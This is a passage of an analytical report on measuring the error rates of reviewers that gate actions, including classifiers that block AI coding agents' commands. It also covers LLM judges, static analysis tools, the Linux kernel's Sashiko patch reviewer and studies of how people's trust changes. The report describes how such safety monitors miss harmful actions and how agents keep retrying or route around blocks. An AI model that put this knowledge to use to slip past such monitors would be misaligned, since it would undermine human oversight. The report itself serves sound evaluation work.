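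The released cases have to be independent of one another. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat advises allowing or blocking the whole checkout session rather than single payments. Labels arrive late because cardholders can take weeks to notice a charge, so Stripe allowed about 60 days for disputes to come in.

Stripe's *How we built it* gives a false positive rate of 0.1% for the company's fraud software and puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000. At those rates, about half of the payments the software blocked would be legitimate, even if it caught every fraudulent one. The article doesn't explain how Stripe measured the 0.1%.

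Random release is harder to justify for a coding agent than for a payment system, because a deleted database may be unrecoverable, while a disputed payment loses a known amount of money. A company could release only reversible actions, run blocked commands in a disposable copy of the workspace, or show the user a random sample of blocked actions and ask for a careful decision. But the false positive rate stays unmeasured for any category of action that the company never releases, and these are likely to be the most dangerous actions. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account of its reviewer mentions random release.

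### How many cases are enough?

Even perfect labels on a sample give a range for the true rate rather than an exact figure. For *x* errors in *n* cases, with *p* = *x* ÷ *n* and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 40 of 10,000 good actions, which gives a confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5% for its false positive rate. It missed 9 of 52 harmful, overeager actions, which gives an interval of about 9% to 30% for its miss rate. The false positive figure is therefore fairly precise, at least for Anthropic's own traffic, but the miss rate is much less certain.

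If a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. This "rule of three" comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the highest rate *p* at which an error-free sample still has a 5% chance of occurring. The guard in TACT-Bench that made no false blocks in 1,242 harmless sessions could therefore still make them in up to 0.24% of such sessions. To show that a reviewer's rate is below 0.4%, a tester needs about 750 good actions without a false block.

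Comparing two reviewers takes larger samples. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each reviewer needs about this many good actions:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 good actions for each reviewer. Telling 0.4% from 0.8% takes about 5,800.

All of these formulas assume that errors are independent, which is rarely true of agents. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in environments with strict security limits. Attempts that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 denials each, mostly because the agent kept retrying. Five of the 88 tasks accounted for half of all denials. These denials came from fixed limits rather than a model, but an agent that keeps retrying would produce similar clusters with either.

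If each session has *m* actions and the errors within a session have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* actions are equivalent to only *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, but if its 10,000 calls came from 100 sessions of 100 calls, with a correlation of 0.05, they would be equivalent to about 1,700 independent calls, and the interval around 0.4% would widen to about 0.2% to 0.8%. An analyst with the raw data can bootstrap instead, by drawing whole sessions at random with replacement, recalculating the rate, repeating this a thousand times and reading the interval off the results.

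### A model as the judge

Human labels are slow and expensive, so companies increasingly use another model to check the reviewer's decisions. That model also makes mistakes, and when the reviewer's errors are rare, the checking model's mistakes can outnumber them.

Let *e* be the reviewer's true error rate, *s* the share of real errors that the judge catches and *a* the share of correct decisions that it wrongly faults. The judge will report an error rate of:

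*r* = *s* × *e* + *a* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the reviewer is wrong in 0.4% of its decisions, and the judge catches every error but marks 1% of correct decisions as wrong. The measured error rate is then 0.4% + 0.996%, or about 1.4%, more than three times the true rate. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about rare policy violations. If one item in 1,000 breaks a policy, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000 produces about as many false detections as real ones.

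Solving the equation for *e* removes the bias:

*e* = (*r* − *a*) ÷ (*s* − *a*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. People first label a calibration set, which shows how often the judge errs in each direction. The uncertainty in those two rates then has to carry over into the final interval:

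variance of *e* ≈ [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *e*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ + *e*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*s* − *a*)²

Here *n* is the number of decisions the judge assessed, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of correct and mistaken decisions in the calibration set. Running the judge on more decisions shrinks only the first term. If the reviewer is usually right, the second term, which comes from the judge marking correct decisions as mistaken, soon dominates.

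In the example above, suppose people had labeled 1,000 correct decisions and the judge had faulted ten of them. The 95% interval for *a* would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Putting those limits into the correction gives a true error rate between zero and 0.9%. The correction removes the bias, but this range is too wide to be of much use.

Auditing a random sample of decisions directly may therefore take fewer human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives how many each method needs for the same precision. Under its formula, a judge that catches every error saves labels only if its rate of false accusations, *a*, is below the error rate it is meant to measure, *e*. With *a* at 1% and *e* at 0.4%, calibrating the judge takes about two and a half times as many human labels as a direct audit.

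Choi and colleagues also tested this in practice. They had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Using the judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed for only six pairs, and for none on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. High agreement did not guarantee that fewer labels would be needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many labels as a direct audit.

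*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this correction. It used a model as a judge to find similar pairs of points in reviews of scientific papers. On the calibration set, the judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones (3.2%). Any reported rate below 3.2% therefore becomes negative after correction, and the paper sets it to zero. A judge with that error rate would be nearly useless for measuring the errors of a reviewer that is wrong 0.4% of the time.

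A judge calibrated on one version of the reviewer may not be correctly calibrated for the next. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of cases changes, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the decision was right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) finds that this condition can fail badly. It measures judges by *s* − *a*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. In one comparison, using a shared calibration ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence. This evidence seems decisive against reusing a calibration untested, so each new version of a reviewer needs at least some fresh human labels.

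Fiedler's simulations favor a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

estimate = human-labeled error rate + *λ* × (judge's rate on all cases − judge's rate on the human-labeled cases)

The analyst chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, *λ* shrinks toward zero, and the estimate is roughly what a human audit alone would give.

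According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest usually reports its judge's uncorrected figure to keep the main measure simple. It applies the correction when the judge's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured level. For a reviewer with a measured error rate of 0.4%, that threshold would be 0.04%, which means the judge wrongly marks one in 2,500 correct decisions as an error.

### Sampling blocks and approvals at different rates

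Most labels in a simple random sample provide little information. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the reviewer blocked 57 (40 wrongly) and approved 9,943, of which about three were harmful. A random sample of 557 decisions would include only about three blocked actions.

With the same number of labels, an auditor could check all 57 blocks and 500 of the approvals. Each block counts once, and each sampled approval counts about 20 times, since it stands for 9,943 ÷ 500 decisions. The false positive rate is 40 ÷ (40 + 9,940), or 0.4%. Labeling the approvals hardly affects the result, because nearly all of them are good whatever the sample shows. A company that wants only the false positive rate can concentrate its labels on blocks.

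The miss rate is much harder to estimate. The 500 sampled approvals would probably include none of the three harmful ones. If so, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.6% for the share of all approvals that are harmful, or about 60 actions. Since the reviewer blocked 17 harmful actions, the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 78%.

The remedy is to sample risky approvals more often and give them smaller weights. Dobi and colleagues sample content with a probability that rises with its risk score and number of views, then weight each item by one divided by that probability. Their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. For a two-stage classifier like Anthropic's, the obvious actions to sample more often are those that the fast filter flagged and the reasoning stage then approved. In Anthropic's own test, more than half of the missed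 overeager actions were in this group.

Very uneven weights make the estimate unstable. When Stripe plotted its precision over a rolling 90 days, the line jumped because a single released payment with a weight of 10,000 could move the estimate as it entered or left the window. A useful check is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling with the strongest preference for risky items gave an effective sample size of only about 1% of the labeled items, and an interval 2.9 times as wide as with a moderate preference. Gao and colleagues cap extreme weights, which steadies the estimate but adds some bias.

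The best way to split labels across groups also depends on what the auditor wants to know. Choi and colleagues grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence and used 200 labels to estimate its overall accuracy. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when each group got the same number of labels, and 2.5 points when larger groups got more. The method worked even though the models were badly overconfident, because the confidence scores were used only to sort the answers into groups.

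### Actions, sessions and users

A rate per action can understate how often people run into blocks. Wu and colleagues found that an approver called CARE blocked 1.3% of commands on one set of test tasks, but 6.4% of the tasks had at least one blocked command. On another set, it blocked 11.6% of commands and interrupted 53.3% of tasks. These figures include correct blocks as well as false ones.

Averages per session can in turn hide differences between users. Suppose 100 users each run 100 good actions and the reviewer makes 40 false blocks, a rate of 0.4% per action. If 40 users have one each, most of them may hardly notice. If two users have 20 each, those two will find the tool unusable and the other 98 will have none. A company that wants to know how users experience the reviewer should also report the share of sessions with a false block, the share of users who had one in a given week,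 and the number that the worst-affected users had.

### Noticing drift after a change

Selective labels can make a reviewer appear to get worse when nothing else has changed. Manapat describes training a second fraud model a year after the first, with the same method and the same kind of data, and getting much worse results. Criminals had adapted somewhat, but the main cause was that the first model had been blocking fraud all year, so the new training data contained only payments it had let through.

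A company can separate a change in the reviewer from a change in the work by running the old and new versions of the reviewer on the same recorded actions. People need to label only the actions on which the two versions disagree. If the old version approved an action that the new one would block, the action ran and its effects may be known. If the old version blocked an action that the new one would approve, the action never ran, so the company still needs an expert's opinion or a random release. The comparison is approximate for agents, because they might have acted differently after a different verdict.

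The judge can also drift. Dobi and colleagues periodically test theirs on expert-labeled examples, which they refresh over time, and send a random part of each day's sample to people. When the measured rate jumps, they have the judge relabel the same items and ask experts to check the ones that contributed most before accepting that the content has changed.

Dobi and colleagues estimate that the smallest relative change that can reliably be detected by comparing two weeks is 0.76 × *h* ÷ *e*, where *h* is half the width of one day's 95% interval and *e* is the usual rate. With 10,000 good actions a day and a false positive rate of 0.4%, *h* is about 0.12 percentage points. The smallest detectable change is then about 24%, enough to notice a rise from 0.4% to 0.5%. Since the false positive rate depends mainly on labels for blocks, this would take only about 57 labels a day in the example above.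 These figures are a best case, though, because errors that persist from one day to the next make the weekly averages less certain.

A policy change needs different treatment because it changes what counts as an error. If a company forbids an action it used to allow, blocking that action is no longer a false positive, so the measured false positive rate falls even though the reviewer hasn't improved. Pinterest handles this by recording which version of the policy each label used and periodically relabeling old samples under the new version.

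## What error rate do people tolerate, and where does "a few percent" come from?

Most published limits on false positives come from companies that build tools for finding bugs in code. The limits range from zero to about 30% and usually apply to the share of warnings that are wrong (one minus precision). No company appears to have set its limit by measuring how trust falls as errors rise.

### Limits from practice

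Coverity is a commercial static analysis tool, which looks for bugs in code without running it. In 2010 its developers reported that a false positive rate above 30% easily causes problems, because users start to ignore the tool and real bugs get lost among the false ones. They aimed for less than 20% in their established checks. When they had to choose, they usually preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs.

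These figures come from years of dealing with customers. Coverity's developers thought a single rate was too simple. They had seen people dismiss the tool when the first few reports, perhaps three, were false. If 20% of warnings are wrong and errors are independent, about one new user in 125 will start with three false reports in a row. At 30% it is about one in 37, and at 50% one in eight. Obviously stupid mistakes also did more damage than subtle ones. Some users called a correct warning false because they didn't understand it. They then trusted the tool less and were quicker to reject the next warning, so the error rate they perceived could rise while the tool stayed the same.

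Google set stricter limits. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes the platform that shows automated warnings to the company's programmers during code review. Each check must stay below 10% effective false positives, and a check that can break the build must have essentially none. Before Google turns on a build-breaking check, engineers run it over the company's whole codebase and send a proposed fix for everything it flags to the teams that own the code. The check can stop a build only after those teams have approved the fixes.

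According to a footnote in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, first author Caitlin Sadowski initially chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily". The footnote adds that the number seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies. That is some support for the limit, but several companies may also use the same round number out of habit.

Google's definition of an effective false positive includes warnings that developers silently ignore, but Google enforces its limit by counting only clicks. The Tricorder team compares the number of clicks on "Not useful" with the number on "Please fix". If the ratio for a check goes above 10%, the team disables the check until its author improves it. In early 2018, programmers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, a ratio of about 5%.

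Google's book on its engineering practices gives the platform's overall effective false positive rate as "just below 5%", which is about what those clicks would give. If the figure does come from clicks, it leaves out most warnings, because Tricorder was already producing 93,000 a day in 2015 and 5,250 clicks would cover only about 6% of that number. Developers also fix problems without clicking anything, so the true rate is unknown.

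Sonar, which sells the code checker SonarQube, advertises a similar figure, a false positive rate of 3.2% among the 137 million issues on which users gave feedback in 2025. Figures like these are one likely source of the idea that a good reviewer is wrong only a few percent of the time. But they describe what a tool achieved, or what its maker says it achieved, so a rate of 3.2% doesn't show that users would have left at 6%.

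Researchers choose limits by convention too. *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can write new bug checks, accepts a check only if at most 25% of its warnings are false. Raising the limit from 10% to 50% increased the share of accepted checks only from 32.05% to 32.83%, because few of the checks that met the other requirements had a rate between those limits.

Some programmers work with tools that exceed all of these limits. At the Chinese technology company Tencent, about 90% of static analysis warnings are false, according to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026). The company's tools are designed more to catch every possible bug than to avoid false alarms. Five employees told the researchers that developers still take the warnings seriously in code review. Five interviews are limited evidence, and the company's review process includes checking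 warnings, so the employees may be describing an obligation more than trust. The paper calls for an urgent reduction in false alarms.

Google had less success with FindBugs, an earlier bug finder for Java. In a company-wide drive in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 of its warnings and fixed 640 (16%), although many of the others were real bugs that weren't important enough to fix. Google then showed the warnings in code review, where effective false positives made developers lose confidence in the tool. By 2014 only 35 developers ran the command-line version, 20 of them just once. The tool's errors aren't the only explanation for this low use, because FindBugs was also slow to deliver results and hard to fit into a programmer's work.

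When O'Callahan was a student, researchers assumed that nobody would use a tool with many false positives. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* (2017), he wrote that developers on several projects were now working through large numbers of likely false positives in case some were real bugs. He wasn't sure why, but suggested that people had come to value the subtle bugs these tools find. His evidence is informal, though it fits Tencent's experience. However, more than two thirds of the papers reviewed in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) mention false positives as a recurring problem for developers.

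### Asking people for a number

For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) sent a survey to 2,000 randomly chosen developers at Microsoft and received 375 replies. In one question, they asked for the largest false positive rate the developer would tolerate, as a percentage of a program analysis tool's results.

| Share of warnings that are false | Developers who would accept it |
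|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 24% |

This is the best evidence that "a few percent" describes what people tolerate rather than how tools perform. To satisfy nine developers in ten, a company would have to keep wrong warnings to about 5%. Christakis and Bird recommend a limit of 15–20%, which seems inconsistent with their own results, since most of the developers would reject a tool at 15% and three quarters would reject one at 20%.

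The same developers were less strict when they had to choose between fewer false positives and finding more real bugs. 49.3% preferred fewer false positives, and 50.7% preferred finding more bugs. The question about a maximum rate did not include this tradeoff, so it was easy to ask for accuracy without giving anything up.

A stated limit also doesn't predict when someone will stop using a tool. Only 9% of the developers had used program analysis and then given it up, mainly because their team no longer required it, they had moved to a team without it, or they couldn't find a tool that suited them. But one developer wrote that many people ignored the team's tool because of its false positives. People may well ignore a tool for years without being counted among those who gave it up.

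A hospital in Copenhagen had spent almost a year preparing to use AI software that diagnoses knee arthritis from X-rays, and the software misclassified its first patient. The team was surprised at how skeptical its members became. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, then polled the radiology department's staff at a morning meeting. On average, the 44 people in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of human readings but only 6.8% of the AI's.

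Those percentages are the share of all X-rays diagnosed wrongly, including missed disease, so they aren't comparable with a limit on wrong warnings. Answers also varied widely. The researchers left out one person who would have allowed humans 30% and AI 80%. With that person included, the gap shrinks from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. The sample included secretaries and administrators as well as people who read X-rays, and everyone answered the question about humans first.

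The staff's 6.8% limit for AI errors was also lower than the error rates found in earlier tests against experts. Human readers had made errors on 10–14% of knee X-rays, and this software on 13%. By that limit, the department would have had to reject the software it had already chosen to use.

Other medical studies differ on whether people hold AI to a stricter standard. The Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, because they thought people naturally make mistakes and technology shouldn't. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of Australian dermatologists wanted an AI's error rate to match that of the best dermatologist. But when patients with an eye disease ranked combinations of features for *The acceptability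 to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, the error rate mattered far more to them than whether a human or an AI made the decision. Ranking forces people to weigh one feature against another, so it may be closer to a real choice than an interview is.

People also predict their own tolerance badly. Before a British hospital service introduced software that prioritizes chest X-rays, radiologists and radiographers expected it to flag too much but said they would accept that because they preferred false positives to missed disease. The software did flag too much, and *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that few of them still found this acceptable after using it.

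### The argument over Linux patches

In March 2026 developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had to decide how many errors to accept from Sashiko, a tool they were already using. Roman Gushchin had just announced the tool, which uses a large language model to review patches, or proposed changes to the kernel. He tested it on 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had all missed, and it found 53% of them, according to LWN's *The Sashiko patch-review system*. Sashiko's developers were less sure of its false positive rate. The news report *Sashiko* quotes their estimate, based on limited manual checks, that the rate was "well within 20 percent range" and that most of the false positives were debatable.

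LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* traces the dispute to a discussion of a routine cleanup of memory code. Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory management, proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's comments. He said he wouldn't apply a set of patches until its authors had resolved or convincingly refuted every question. Sashiko only writes comments, but Morton's rule would have given it nearly the power to block patches.

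Morton supported his proposal with a count of replies to messages in which he had mentioned Sashiko's reviews. In 22 cases the authors agreed that their patches needed changes, in two they said no change was needed, and in one he couldn't tell. Another 10 to 15 messages had no reply yet. Stoakes (2026), a maintainer in the same part of the kernel, answered on the mailing list that the success rate was at best 22 out of 35, or 63%, and that a review counted as a success if even one of its comments was right. In his experience, only about half of the individual comments were at all valid.

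The two men's figures are compatible. If a review has *k* comments and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) extracted 466 comments from 204 reviews of memory patches, or about 2.3 per review. At that rate, a 63% success rate per review corresponds to about 35% per comment. Leaving out the unanswered messages and the one unclear case gives 22 successes out of 24, which corresponds to about 66% per comment. Stoakes's estimate of 50% lies between the two. This is only a rough check, because correct comments probably cluster in certain reviews, but it shows how Morton could see a "really high hit rate" from the same tool that Stoakes finds wrong half the time.

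Stoakes was already using Sashiko as an aid in his own reviews and didn't want to get rid of it. When Morton proposed to hold back patches, Stoakes suggested waiting until more than 90% of its output was useful. In a later message, he called a figure above about 50% "a reasonable ask". He objected mainly to the duty to answer every comment. Some comments took an expert to understand, a second run could produce new ones, and a newcomer might keep rewriting a patch to satisfy a comment that was wrong. He also pointed out that maintainers earn trust in their judgment over time, and that Morton's rule would give Sashiko the same standing without a similar record.

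Gushchin, who built the tool, saw the trade-off differently. He told Stoakes he thought a system that found every bug would be attractive even with a false positive rate of, say, 20%. In an earlier message, Gushchin (2026) had said that instructions meant to prevent false positives also made the reviewer miss real problems. He also suggested sending every comment to the patch's author but copying in the maintainers only when the problem was serious.

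In *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, mirabilos (2026) mocked the idea that a 20% rate was fine as long as the tool found some bugs. A developer called pbonzini replied that most people he had talked to found the rate acceptable. He said Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his patch sets, and that he would accept more errors from it than from Coverity because it can look up related code and find higher-level problems.

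Another commenter, pm215, disagreed, saying that whatever the tool, he still has to read a false report, work out what it means, confirm that it is wrong and dismiss it. He added that answering a human reviewer's mistaken question at least teaches the reviewer something, while a tool's false positive is "pure loss". In *Neat*, the developer calvinowens (2026) found that rejecting false reports often taught him something, though he understood why someone short of time would see them only as a burden.

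iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, raised a different risk. People usually assume that a developer who receives a false report will do nothing. If the report is convincing, the developer may "fix" correct code and introduce a bug. A reviewer could then catch half of the existing bugs and still make the code worse.

A correct comment can also be unwelcome. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, 19% of the reviews with findings described bugs that were in the surrounding code before the patch. In those reviews, the older bugs took up 28% of the text on average. The patch's author may see such a comment as a false positive because the bug is somebody else's, even though fixing it would improve the kernel. The analysis sorted comments by subject and didn't check whether they were right, so both sides still didn't know the true false positive rate.

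By May, parts of the project had reached different decisions. The developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, first had Sashiko send its reviews only to the patch's author and the maintainer. Tso (2026) reported, without giving a number, that they found the false positive rate low enough and would ask for the reviews to go to their public mailing list. In the same month, a developer in the thread *Stop false review statements* objected to Sashiko adding the tag "Reviewed-by", which kernel reviewers use to vouch for a patch, and cited Sashiko's many false positives as one reason. So people who knew the tool well and had the same evidence disagreed about whether its error rate was acceptable, largely because they were asking it to do different things.

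### What a false warning costs

The formula that Trębacz and colleagues use for OpenAI's code reviewer explains much of this disagreement. It gives the minimum probability of being correct that a comment needs to be worth posting. In the earlier example, checking a comment took 5 minutes, a false alarm wasted another 10, and the bug would have wasted an hour, so the minimum was 21%. For a bug that would waste only 10 minutes, the minimum is (5 + 10) ÷ (10 + 10), or 75%. The same developer should therefore accept a tool that is wrong in up to 79% of its comments about serious bugs, but only 25% of its comments about small ones.

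In the Linux argument, pbonzini was talking about the work saved and pm215 about the work of checking, and both may be right. Suppose a deep bug would take ten hours to track down later, and a report about it takes an hour to check. With the same 10 minutes for a false alarm, the report is worth reading if it is more than 11% likely to be right. But the person who checks the report is often not the one who saves the ten hours. A maintainer who reads reports on other people's patches puts in most of the effort, while the kernel's users benefit. This could explain why Stoakes wanted a higher precision than Gushchin did.

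The formula can also be turned round to ask how harmful a false alarm must be for a given limit to make sense:

cost of a false alarm = (*P* × cost saved − cost of checking) ÷ (1 − *P*)

For a bug that would cost an hour and a comment that takes 5 minutes to check, the common limits imply the following costs.

| Share of warnings that may be wrong | Implied cost of one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2 hours |
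| 20% | 3.6 hours |
| 10% | 8 hours |
| 5% | 17 hours |

Reading one mistaken comment doesn't take 17 hours, so a 5% limit makes sense for such bugs only if each false alarm also makes people ignore later warnings, including correct ones. Otherwise, a strict limit suits warnings about minor problems. If a false alarm takes the original 10 minutes, Google's 10% limit would be right for a problem that wastes about 7 minutes. That may be close to realistic for Tricorder, since many of its checks concern style and readability. The calculation assumes that all of a tool's warnings are equally likely to be right. If they aren't, the tool should drop the doubtful ones, and the average precision of the rest will be higher than the minimum.

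Developers' tolerance for false positives also depends on how and when a warning appears. At Microsoft, 55% of developers said they were more willing to deal with false positives that are easy to recognize than with false positives in critical code. At Google, developers considered 74% of the problems that the compiler flagged to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in use, partly because testing had removed the serious bugs from that code. For one of Tricorder's checks, 75% of the complaints came from people who had misread the message, and rewriting it or linking to an explanation resolved these complaints.

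Tolerance can grow as well. Google's book describes a tool that suggests ways to make Java code more readable. Users worried at first that it would produce too much noise, but after Google improved it in response to their feedback, they asked for more of its suggestions.

For a gate, the calculation is simpler, because an agent can often deal with a block without anybody having to check it. If *c* is the cost of a false block and *h* is the harm that a correct block prevents, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above:

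*c* ÷ (*h* + *c*)

Suppose that a harmful command would destroy a day's work (8 hours), and a false block delays the user by one minute while the agent tries something else. Blocking is then worthwhile if the command has more than a 0.2% chance of being harmful. In the earlier example with Anthropic's error rates, about 30% of the blocks were correct, which is far above that minimum. But if a false block stops an agent that is working overnight, and the user loses 8 hours, the minimum rises to 50% and the same gate falls short of it. The user's tolerance should depend far more on whether the agent can continue after a false block than on a difference of a few percentage points in the error rate.

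### How often a user meets an error

If a user judges a gate by whether it interrupted them today, their judgment will depend on how many actions they took as well as on the error rate. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is *f*, the chance of at least one false block in *n* good actions is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| False positive rate | 20 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
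| 0.4% | 8% | 18% | 55% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | over 99.9% |

At Anthropic's published rate of 0.4%, more than half of sessions with 200 reviewed actions include a false block. At 5%, a session with only 20 actions has a 64% chance of one. A long session at the lower rate and a short session at the higher rate can therefore feel about equally reliable, although the reviewer with the higher rate makes more than twelve times as many mistakes per action.

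These figures count every false block, including ones the agent works around without the user's help. In OpenAI's snapshot of its own reviewer, the agent stopped to ask the user after three of seven denials. If the same share applied to false blocks at a rate of 0.4%, the user would have to deal with at least one false block in about 29% of 200-action sessions, instead of 55%. Seven denials are too few for a reliable estimate, but a better agent can clearly make the same reviewer seem more accurate.

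As agents take on longer tasks, a company has to keep reducing the false positive rate to keep the number of interruptions per session constant. At the same rate, a reviewer that seemed fine when sessions had 20 actions will interrupt ten times as often per session when they have 200.

### What "a few percent" can mean

A 5% limit on the share of *warnings* that are wrong is a cautious target, and most developers say they would accept it. Neither the surveys nor the evidence from practice shows trust collapsing just above 5%. Google allows each check up to 10%, Coverity's developers reported trouble above 30%, and some kernel developers chose to keep a reviewer that one of them judged to be wrong about half the time. Laboratory experiments are better suited to finding a threshold in behavior because they can hold everything but the error rate constant.

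These sources don't support 5% as a limit on the share of *good actions* that a gate blocks, because they measured something else. Applying the tool makers' limits to a gate gives much lower rates. In the earlier example, the reviewer blocked 17 harmful actions out of 10,000. With that many correct blocks, Google's 10% limit would allow only about two false blocks, and Coverity's 30% limit about seven. The reviewer makes 40 false blocks at a false positive rate of 0.4%, and 499 at 5%.

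A gate that meets neither of those limits may still be worth using, since the agent can recover from most false blocks in seconds. A limit on the share of sessions that a false block disturbs would be more useful. To keep that share at or below one in 20, a company needs a false positive rate no higher than about 0.26% when sessions have 20 good actions, and about 0.026% when they have 200.

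## How does trust change when people see the reviewer make a mistake?

In laboratory experiments, people's trust in an automated aid drops each time they see it make a mistake, and it takes about three correct answers to make up for one wrong one. Trust drops less when people can understand the mistake, and people are more willing to use an imperfect system if they can correct it. Most of these experiments used error rates of 10% or more, so there is less evidence about what happens near 5%.

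### Measuring trust

Researchers have usually measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment, which can't show whether trust was rising or falling. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) instead asked for a rating after every trial. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then took a memory test. In each of 40 trials, they picked the picture they remembered from a pair, saw which one an image recognition aid suggested, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a slider from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was wrong in 10%, 20% or 30% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

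Trust scores depend on the scale used. After the last trial, people whose aid was wrong 10% of the time gave it an average trust rating of 82 on the slider. Immediately afterwards, the same people averaged 65 and 72 on two longer questionnaires. A score of 70 therefore means little by itself, and it is more useful to compare groups on the same scale.

Other experiments measure trust by a choice, typically between a person's own judgment and the machine's, but that choice also depends on how much people trust themselves. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that people use automation when they trust it more than their own ability to do the task by hand. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models of reliance that also include the stakes. A programmer may therefore keep using a reviewer they trust less after its mistakes, because checking every command by hand seems worse.

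### What one mistake costs

The table shows how the slider moved on average in the memory test, depending on who was right.

| First choice | Aid's suggestion | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

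People lost the most trust in the aid when its mistake led them to give up a right answer, and significantly less when they ignored the bad suggestion. The aid had made the same error in both cases, so people were judging it partly by the outcome. If this carries over to approval gates, a false block that an agent gets around in seconds should reduce trust less than one that stops a night's work.

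For someone who chose the right picture anyway, one mistake cancelled the trust gained from about three correct suggestions (3.7 ÷ 1.2). If the changes stayed that size, trust would hold steady when about a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, rise at lower error rates and fall at higher ones. The final scores of 82 at an error rate of 10%, 74 at 20% and 57 at 30% roughly fit this. At 5%, there would be 19 correct suggestions for each mistake, enough to make up for it about six times over. That is an extrapolation, though, and a mistake may reduce trust more when mistakes are rare and unexpected.

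### A model of how trust settles

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running tally of good and bad experiences:

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

The starting values of α and β represent the person's initial attitude. Each success adds an amount *u* to α, and each failure adds an amount *v* to β. For most people *v* is larger than *u*, so failures weigh more. As the tally grows, each new experience changes the ratio less, and trust settles. If the system's error rate is *e*, it settles at:

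long-run trust = (1 − *e*)*u* ÷ [(1 − *e*)*u* + *ev*]

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with simulated drones. The drones looked for threats and were wrong 10%, 20% or 30% of the time. The model's predictions were typically off by about 7 points out of 100, compared with 10 for an older model. It needed each person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth rating after that to make these predictions.

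To illustrate the model, the paper sets *u* to 20 and *v* to 50, which gives the following levels of trust.

| Error rate | 0.4% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trust, out of 100 | 99 | 98 | 88 | 78 | 62 | 48 |

Trust falls fastest at the lowest error rates, and there is no particular rate at which it collapses. It drops about 12 points when the error rate rises from zero to 5%, and about 6 when it rises from 25% to 30%. This is weak evidence that the first few percent matter most, because nobody in the experiment used a system with an error rate below 10%, and a smooth formula can't produce a threshold even if real people have one.

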